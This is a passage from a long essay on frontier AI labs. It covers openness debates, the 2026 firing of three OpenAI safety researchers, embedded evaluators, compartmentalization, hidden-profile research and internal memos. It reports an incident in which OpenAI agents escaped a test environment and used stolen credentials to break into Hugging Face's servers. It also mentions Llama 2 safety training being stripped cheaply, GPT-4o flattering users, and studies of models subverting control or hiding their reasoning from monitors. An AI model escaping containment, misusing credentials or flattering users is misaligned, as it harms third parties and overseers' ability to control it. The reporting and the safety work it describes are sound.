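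*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be to be safely ignored. Suppose a present problem does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe would do 10,000. If the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, its expected harm is 10 units, so it deserves more attention than the present problem. At 0.001%, its expected harm is only 0.1 units. Critics distrust the argument because nobody can measure such probabilities well. The calculation also leaves out how much difference another researcher could make to either problem.

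Alignment researchers argue in turn that work on present harms misses the largest danger. Roytburg and Miller also describe an engineering objection, which is that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to guide changes to a model. Ethics researchers can reply that present harms are certain, and that a technical fix does little if the company had no good reason to build the product. A respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, expected catastrophe to come from structural harms that accumulate slowly. On that view, the two teams may be working on different stages of the same problem. The security incidents of summer 2026 have also made it harder to separate present harm from future harm.

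Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern about one kind of AI risk reduces concern about the other. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either no headlines or five news headlines on one topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. Participants then rated AI's potential to cause different outcomes.

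Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which supports the distraction argument. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

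This is good evidence against a simple form of the argument, although a few headlines cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. It reveals little about companies, where two teams may compete for the same post even though the public can worry about both dangers at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and institutions' priorities. To test the argument inside a lab, researchers would need to compare both teams' staff, compute and influence on launches before and after executives took up long-term risk, and no frontier lab has published those figures.

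## What to publish and share outside the company

When Google told Timnit Gebru to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, the dispute was partly about who decides what a company's researchers may publish. Frontier labs argue about this often, and the arguments get confused because people use "openness" to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of openness

- Publishing methods means explaining how the company built a model, in enough detail for other researchers to learn from it.
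- Releasing weights lets anyone download the finished model, run it and change it.
- Disclosing risks and test results means telling the public how a model behaved in tests and what has gone wrong inside the company.
- Admitting outside examiners means showing another organisation systems and documents that the company keeps from the public.

A company can practise one kind of openness without the others. Meta let people download its Llama models but did not release their training data. Anthropic has never released Claude's weights but publishes long safety reports. Individuals also favour one kind of openness and oppose another. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, wanted outside evaluators to work inside the company but insisted he had never shared its intellectual property, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to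 safety* (2026).

The usual argument for publishing methods is that other scientists can then find mistakes. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, for example, corrected earlier advice on how to balance model size and training data. But every competitor could also use the correction to get a better model from the same chips.

Releasing weights spreads power, because a university or small business can study and adapt a model without asking a large company for permission. The main objection is misuse. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, and Meta could not take the model back.

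People who want companies to disclose risks care mostly about accountability, since customers and regulators cannot judge a model from its maker's assurances. Disclosing a fault can also alert other labs that may have it without knowing. But a detailed account of a failure can help an attacker repeat it, and it gives lawyers material for a lawsuit.

Outside examiners can check a company's claims without revealing its secrets to the public. OpenAI has argued that they protect it against "self-confirmation". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks. Examiners may come across valuable secrets by accident or uncover misconduct that brings legal trouble, and helping them takes staff time. Each extra person with access is also another target for thieves or spies.

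### OpenAI stops sharing its methods

OpenAI's founders wrote in December 2015 that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk and other founders in an email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything for a while because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

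OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. It chose an email that suited its case, but the wording is clear enough that Musk can hardly argue he never accepted secrecy. Researchers who joined because of OpenAI's public promise of openness have a better complaint, since Sutskever had presented openness partly as a way to recruit them.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, but it expected that sharing safety and policy research would become more important. Its GPT-4 report of March 2023 roughly followed this plan. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and compute, citing both competition and safety, but it published a long account of the model's risks and of tests by outside experts. Critics objected that they could not look for sources of bias in the training data without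 knowing what it contained.

Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly. He also said that, for the moment, OpenAI was keeping its work secret more because of competition than safety. This is useful evidence because safety was the more flattering explanation.

OpenAI has remained secretive about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index of AI companies, lists the five largest sources of new human-generated training data and the instructions given to the people who produced it as "not disclosed."

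### Google DeepMind's papers and Meta's weights

Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In February 2023 Jeff Dean told staff that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products, the Washington Post reported. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported further restrictions at Google DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists. The lab had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

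Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Both accounts may be accurate. But a delay that does Google little harm can seriously hurt a researcher, because a competitor may publish the same idea first and future employers look at publications.

The argument at Meta was about whether to release model weights. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that Meta could afford to give its models away because it did not sell access to them, and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. A year later the New York Times reported that Alexandr Wang and other senior members of the new superintelligence lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, Meta's most powerful open model, in favour of a closed one. A spokesperson said Meta's position on open source had not changed.

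About two weeks after that report, Zuckerberg wrote that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta's next major model might be closed. Safety may have been a real concern, but Meta had also just spent billions of dollars on its new lab and might want to sell access to the results.

### A complaint from OpenAI's economists

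In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, since it was the one putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said the economists' work included studying where disruption might arise.

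That September, OpenAI had published a test in which the best models came close to matching experienced professionals on many work tasks. This is evidence against a general ban on publishing unwelcome findings, but managers could still have favoured some research questions and discouraged others. A finished draft that OpenAI had refused to publish would be better evidence than either side's statements.

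### The three researchers OpenAI fired

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

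Both men also studied monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra that might make this harder. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

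The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed all three. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, the company said at the time that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. A week later the researchers addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory groups. The letter and their posts on X give these answers:

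| Accusation, as the researchers describe it | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Korbak communicated with METR in the wrong way. | Talking to METR was his job. He tried to follow the policies as they then stood. |
| Balesni spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. | He was working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, and board members and senior executives knew about it. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. |
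| Wang accessed an executive's email. | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT did not remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
| Rumour: they leaked the Astra story to The Information. | They were not the source, and the article undermined their own work. |
| Rumour: they shared a board-level memo. | Nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them, and they believed it was a mistaken assumption. |

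OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

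Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken. It also found no report of an outside review of either account. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the same sensitive information or private employment records. It could still have told the researchers about that evidence, but Korbak says he received no details and nothing in writing.

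The motive is also disputed. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, and all three had publicly called for slower development or raised safety concerns in September. But according to their own letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for such a slowdown, so supporting one was evidently not enough to get someone fired. OpenAI could still have punished these three for a breach it would have forgiven in a less outspoken colleague.

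Korbak could not help METR investigate without discussing things that OpenAI kept from the public, so much of the disagreement is about which details he could share and who had to approve them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies as it went along. Senior people supported Balesni, but general support for a project may not amount to permission to share a particular document. OpenAI had published confidentiality terms for outside testers, but those terms do not necessarily cover what an employee should say to testers in an emergency. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

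OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for feedback after checking it for sensitive material, which he considered normal practice. He also thought his memo to the board about weak security had contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denied. The two cases suggest that safety staff and OpenAI's managers had disagreed for at least two years about what counts as ordinary contact with outside experts.

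### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator has nearly the same access as an employee and usually works in the company's offices.

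METR first tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this turned up several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood had a harder time at OpenAI that summer. They were on site for only six days, could not query the model involved, and had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

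Amodei then committed Anthropic to a continuing arrangement, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had received such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

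OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

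Apollo also won the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because a report that finds no problems means little if the assessors could not look where problems were likely.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but thought the company had fallen short of the pledge. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least quarterly, which a six-week visit cannot provide.

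OpenAI has reasons for caution. People often move between evaluators and labs, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. An assessor who sees everything could be working for a competitor a year later. OpenAI's rules for the programme therefore cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. They also have a section on discussions with employees, a subject the fired researchers had asked for clarity on.

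In their letter, the three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR. The access is narrower than Altman promised, but no public evidence connects this with the firings.

### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

Six days after announcing the assessors, OpenAI published the pretraining-loss record that showed its models improving much faster in 2026. Labs usually keep such figures private because competitors can use them to judge how well training is going.

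Mowshowitz called the release "an excellent sign". It may have been an offer of cooperation, since companies that agree to limit the pace of development need to know how fast each is moving. Pachocki, who announced the figures, had already proposed such limits. Anthropic published its own loss curve 12 days after the release.

A more cynical interpretation is that OpenAI was competing, using the figures to tell investors and potential recruits that its research was going very well and to pressure Anthropic to show that it was keeping up. Because OpenAI left out the compute behind each model, competitors could see that it had improved without learning how. Anthropic's quick response fits either interpretation.

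OpenAI may have wanted both. If it meant the figures to be the basis for an agreement, other companies would need a way to check them. OpenAI's calculation uses its private code, so outsiders cannot repeat it unless the company gives an assessor both the code and the models.

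## Restricting information among staff

Companies also decide what their own employees may know. One method is compartmentalization, which limits information about a project to staff cleared for it. Intelligence agencies have long worked this way, but many AI researchers come from universities, where people expect colleagues to talk openly about their work.

### How compartments work

A company first lists the people who may know about a project. It gives the project a code name so staff can book a room or label a folder without revealing the subject. It moves the code and documents to repositories and chat channels that only people on the list can open. In stricter versions, it also moves the work to locked rooms or to computers with no internet connection. Conversation is the hardest to control, because cleared staff have to check that everyone present is on the list before they mention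 the project.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), follows one request from a fictional Dr. Chen through increasingly strict systems. Chen selects training data and wants to know how another team's valuable training recipe performs with different kinds of data.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | What Dr. Chen gets |
|---|---|---|
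| No compartments | None in particular | The full recipe, pasted into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | A summary from the other team's leader, after her manager asks |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A summary without the techniques, sent through a monitored channel |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | A similar summary that two people have approved, marked so that a leak can be traced to her copy |
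| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A summary carried over by hand, from people whose names she doesn't know |

Level 1 adds ordinary security, but any employee can still read the recipe. Dr. Chen gets an answer every time, but from level 2 onwards someone else decides how much she needs to know, and she cannot check the summary against the recipe.

### What is known about each lab

The best-documented case is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, code-named Strawberry. Only employees cleared for the project could discuss it, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which relays a 2025 Financial Times report. Staff called the system "information tenting" and had to confirm that the people they spoke to were in the same "tent", according to the trade website Design & Reuse. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but OpenAI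 has since refined the approach.

The newspaper's sources were "several people close to" the company, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. They said OpenAI had begun tightening its security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's answers. Limiting what staff could see would not have prevented that, since anyone with an account can collect a chatbot's answers. OpenAI said no specific breach had prompted the changes, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, which also reported that the restrictions had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

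*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes much looser controls at the same company. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said it had stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, restricted repositories. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI had restricted access to a few important projects and left the rest open.

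Less is public about the other labs. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, writes in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that the company now has "many silos and secrets", but he admits he has very little idea of what happens there. Amodei, a better source, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic limited how many people knew about each of its most valuable training techniques. The reported rules at Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, are mostly aimed at outsiders. It had only about 20 employees in early 2025, so it had little need to restrict information among them.

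| Company | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Restricted repositories for much of its most sensitive work | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Project clearances, limits on conversation, biometric locks, offline computers | Anonymous, through the Financial Times |
| Anthropic | Few people know each valuable technique | Amodei |
| Anthropic | Two people must authorise access to model weights | Anthropic, in 2025 |
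| Google DeepMind | Security levels for weights, based on RAND's | Its published safety framework |
| Safe Superintelligence | Job candidates put their phones in a container that blocks signals | The Wall Street Journal, in 2025 |

Google DeepMind's entry concerns theft of the weights, and it does not show what staff may know about one another's projects.

### The security case

Anyone who stole a model's weights would have a finished model without paying to train it. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company. The report identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Among other measures, RAND recommended reducing the number of people with access to the weights.

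Strict control of a model's weights should do little harm to debate among staff, because nobody needs a copy to argue about whether to release the model. The weights are files, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers.

Methods are harder to protect because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. Amodei said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained a year's worth of improvements could reach the same performance with about a third of the compute. The 20 experts the researchers consulted worried most about human weaknesses such as bribery and careless talk, which server security does not prevent. Restricting what each employee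 knows reduces how much any one person can give away.

The threat from insiders is real. In 2024, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files on AI while secretly working for Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

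Both cases also suggest that compartments have limits. Ding's job gave him access to confidential material, so he would have been on some of the lists. An AI assistant that can search the whole company may also show people information they aren't cleared for, a danger Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention.

Some of the pressure for secrecy came from employees. Reuters' sources said OpenAI staff had warned senior leaders and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI's spokesperson said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. One source said the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the production engineers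 to security infrastructure in August. A safety researcher who fears that a careless government could steal a dangerous model may support restricting information among staff, even though this makes it harder to question colleagues' work.

The experts in RAND's study disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth it. Most on both sides accepted the security need and agreed that the measures would greatly hinder productivity and collaboration.

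### What secrecy does to debate

Staff who have not heard of a project cannot judge its risks. They may learn about it only when leaders announce it to the company. By then the training run is over, and partners may have a launch date. Objections that might have changed the design earlier now have to be strong enough to reverse a decision.

When a company restricts information to protect a secret, it can shut out staff whose advice it needs. The disputed technique behind Astra, for example, was commercially valuable but might have made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. A research leader's clearance list for protecting the method could easily leave out the staff who study monitoring.

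Reviewers inside the compartment have a related problem. They depend on the project's staff to choose which results to show them, even when nobody wants to hide anything. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. The volume of work already makes some filtering necessary, and secrecy adds a second filter.

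Compartments also make it harder for people to find out that colleagues share their doubts. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many members of a group privately disagree with something but each assumes the others accept it. A researcher who is allowed to discuss a project with only nine people, all of whom chose to work on it, has little chance of learning that colleagues elsewhere have the same doubts.

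But people don't necessarily voice their doubts when information is shared openly. Vendrov joined Anthropic when about 40 people worked in its office. He doubted that its alignment research would work on stronger models, but his colleagues were brilliant and he could not win the arguments, so he "swallowed" his doubts. He recalled this more than three years later, and he describes leaders as very responsive to criticism.

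### Hidden-profile experiments

Suppose three teams each know a different reason to delay a launch, and all three know the same two reasons to go ahead. Each team knows two reasons to launch and one to delay. Together they have three reasons to delay, but they will find this out only if they share what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

Garold Stasser and William Titus tested it in 1985. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, the researchers divided it so that each member saw only part of candidate A's strengths and part of candidate B's weaknesses:

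| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| What each member read | 2 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 1 bad |
| What the four knew together | 8 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 4 bad |

Candidate A was the best choice on the full evidence, and 83% of the fully informed groups chose A, compared with only 24% of the groups whose information was divided among members. Members of the divided groups were free to share what they knew, but they mostly discussed what they had all read, which favoured B.

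Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. If this is an odds ratio, as is usual in such analyses, a group that would be right 80% of the time with full information would be right about a third of the time with a hidden profile. Groups did no better face to face than over computers, so moving a discussion from Slack to a meeting room may not help much.

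Most participants were students who had just met, with little at stake and little time to talk. Staff at an AI lab can argue for weeks, write things down and ask an expert. The researchers also designed the tasks so that the shared evidence would mislead people. Nobody knows how often shared evidence is misleading in a launch decision, and in a real company it may usually point the right way.

The company's problem is harder than the students' because the students were free to share everything, while staff in separate compartments are not. In a 1995 experiment, Stasser and two colleagues found that groups discussed more of the evidence scattered among their members when everybody knew who had expert information on which subject. Dr. Chen at level 5 would lack that knowledge and so would not know whom to ask.

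### Possible remedies

A company can clear some safety staff for every sensitive project, so that at least a few people can compare them. But project leaders may influence who gets clearance, and a reviewer who finds something worrying cannot ask uncleared colleagues whether they agree. A reviewer with access to everything is also the person a spy would most like to recruit. At RAND's level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments may work in only one at a time, so the company would need to make an exception for these reviewers.

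Written summaries reach more people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, within limits for highly sensitive information. But employees can only ask about models they know exist, and the limits are likely to apply to the most secret projects. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic committed to sharing summaries with its staff. This means staff don't have to know when to ask, but they still depend on whoever wrote the summary.

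Internal reporting lines let someone inside a compartment raise a concern without telling uncleared colleagues. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on whether they supported a culture of speaking up. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 received 90%, partly for anonymous reporting, and Microsoft and xAI received 75%. OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but does not promise to protect people from retaliation. (The paper puts the other eight companies at 10% or lower, but OpenAI is one of the eight.)

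These scores measure what companies have written in one document, and OpenAI has a separate policy on raising concerns. The scores don't show whether employees use the channels or what happens to those who do. Anthropic's channel, as the paper describes it, was for breaches of its safety policy, so it would not obviously cover a researcher who thought a project broke no rule but was still a bad idea.

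Directors can in principle get information from every compartment. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight because the board's safety committee can review decisions and demand information from management, and the board itself can reverse a decision. But the committee needs to know what to ask for, and the board's experience before November 2023 gives reason to doubt that it always will. Employees can tell directors what to ask about only if they know enough themselves. The OpenAI staff who took their security worries to the board could see the systems they were complaining about.

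## Memos, all-hands meetings and internal forums

Employees at frontier labs argue about projects largely in writing, in shared documents and on chat software such as Slack. The labs also hold all-hands meetings, which the whole company can attend. These channels differ in who can speak and in how much employees risk by disagreeing.

| Channel | Who can speak | Who sees it | What a reply costs | How it can change a decision |
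|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's essay | The chief executive or another senior leader | Usually the whole company | A junior employee has to contradict the boss by name | It sets priorities, and teams move people and chips to match |
| Dissenting memo | Anyone with the time to write one | Whoever the author chooses, and anyone they forward it to | Readers can ignore it, but an answer commits them in writing | It gives a decision-maker new evidence or a worked-out alternative |
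| All-hands question | Anyone the host calls on, or whose question wins enough votes | Everyone at the meeting | The questioner takes a risk in front of colleagues | It makes a leader give reasons that staff can quote later |
| Chat thread | Any member of the channel | All members, including those who read it later | Very little, since an emoji is enough | It shows how many people agree |
| Anonymous board or meme page | Any employee | Much of the company | Almost nothing | It warns leaders about morale, but rarely settles a particular question |

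The table leaves out private conversations with a manager, which are probably how most people raise doubts. These conversations are fairly safe, but colleagues with the same doubts don't learn about them.

### Why a public objection can do more than private doubts

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies are powerful partly because each person in the audience can see that the others are watching too.

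Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara all think a launch should wait, and an executive will postpone it only if all three object. A successful objection is worth 1 to each of them, and a failed one costs 4 in lost reputation. If p is the chance that the other two will join in, Anna gains from objecting when:

p − 4(1 − p) > 0

This requires p to be above 80%. At first, Anna thinks there is a 70% chance that Ben shares her doubts and a 70% chance that Clara does. If these chances are independent, p is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so she says nothing.

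Now suppose a friend privately tells each of them that the other two have doubts. Anna no longer wonders what Ben and Clara think. But she doesn't know whether they have heard about each other and about her, and they won't risk objecting unless they have. If she gives each of them a 70% chance of having heard, p is still 49%, and all three stay silent.

Then Ben posts his doubts in a channel that all three read, and Anna and Clara reply that they agree. Each can see that the others have seen the replies, so p is close to 100% and they object together, even though nobody has learned anything new about the launch itself.

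The same thread could have shown Ben that he was alone. A leader's post also makes the leader's view common knowledge, and if nobody replies, doubters may take their colleagues' silence for agreement.

Public support from colleagues can make a belief common knowledge outside the company too. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, two current colleagues backed him under their own names. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, as writing that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. Anyone at Anthropic who privately agreed now knew that colleagues had read the same words.

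### Amodei's talks and posts

Dario Amodei speaks to all of Anthropic for about an hour every two weeks. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he brings a three- or four-page document, talks through three or four topics, such as new models, products and geopolitics, and then takes questions. The talk is called the "Dario Vision Quest", a name he tried to resist because it suggested taking drugs. He also has a Slack channel where he responds to questions and to concerns raised in staff surveys.

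Anthropic then had about 2,500 employees, and Amodei thought they would lose something if his views reached them through six layers of managers instead of directly from him. He estimated he spent at least a third of his time on the company's culture. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, compares Amodei's bluntness with the "radical transparency" of the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio, whose critics say such openness can make employees more guarded.

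Amodei said he could be "entirely unfiltered" because Anthropic tried to hire people it trusted. That trust became harder to rely on as the company grew. By August 2026 he was worried that new recruits did not share the mission, according to Landymore (2026), whose headline, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, is much harsher than the worry the article describes.

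In a post that reached WIRED in July 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would enrich "dictators". "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, according to The American Bazaar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts the plan with his earlier argument that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Anthropic had previously turned down Saudi money.

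According to WIRED, Amodei reasoned that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. He distinguished a purely financial stake from building large data centres in the Gulf, which he still opposed because it would give those governments control over part of the AI supply chain. He admitted that investors could still gain influence if Anthropic hoped they would fund the next round too. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without conditions and refusing if investors asked for more.

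He expected outsiders to call the company hypocritical, and they did. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) described an "ethical reversal", and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* grouped Anthropic with companies that had abandoned their principles to pay for infrastructure. The plan went ahead despite the leak, and in September 2025 Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round.

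### Altman's "code red"

In a memo on 1 December 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, giving higher priority to its speed, reliability and personalisation. The Wall Street Journal and The Information reported that OpenAI would postpone work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on Pulse, a feature that prepares a personal morning briefing. Altman encouraged staff to transfer temporarily to the ChatGPT work and set up a daily call for the people responsible for it.

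A memo to everyone is an efficient way for a chief executive to set priorities across teams. If a manager on the ChatGPT team asks another team for engineers, both know what the chief executive wants, and each knows that the other has read the memo. Private instructions to each team would make it easier to stall.

The order had a drawback that safety staff would have recognised. The Journal later reported that Altman wanted to improve the chatbot through "better use of user signals", and user ratings had helped make GPT-4o flatter people earlier that year. A company can use such data more carefully, and OpenAI had by then added tests for sycophancy.

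OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. The company had probably done most of the work on the model by then, so the release is weak evidence of what the code red achieved. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February, so the delay to advertising was short.

Altman also told staff in a memo that a forthcoming model had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. The memo reached the press within about a day, and the claim would have reassured investors as well as employees. He may not have written it with investors in mind, but a chief executive whose memos leak so quickly has good reason to consider both audiences.

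### Memos from below

Google engineer Luke Sernau wrote the company's best-known dissenting memo, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI." Bloomberg reported that he posted it on an internal system in early April 2023 and that colleagues shared it thousands of times. An anonymous person then put it on a public chat server, and the research firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May.

Sernau argued that Google was watching the wrong competitor and overlooking the people building on free models. Meta's first Llama model had leaked in March, and within weeks hobbyists had learned to adapt it cheaply by training a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. He wrote that these hobbyists were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He thought customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about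 as good, and he wanted Google to publish small models and work with outside developers.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later said he disagreed with the memo's conclusions. In February 2024 Google released Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, but kept its strongest models closed. The memo may have helped people who already wanted open models, but there is no public evidence that it changed Google's decision. Sernau's forecast for Google was also too pessimistic, since many customers have paid for closed models since then.

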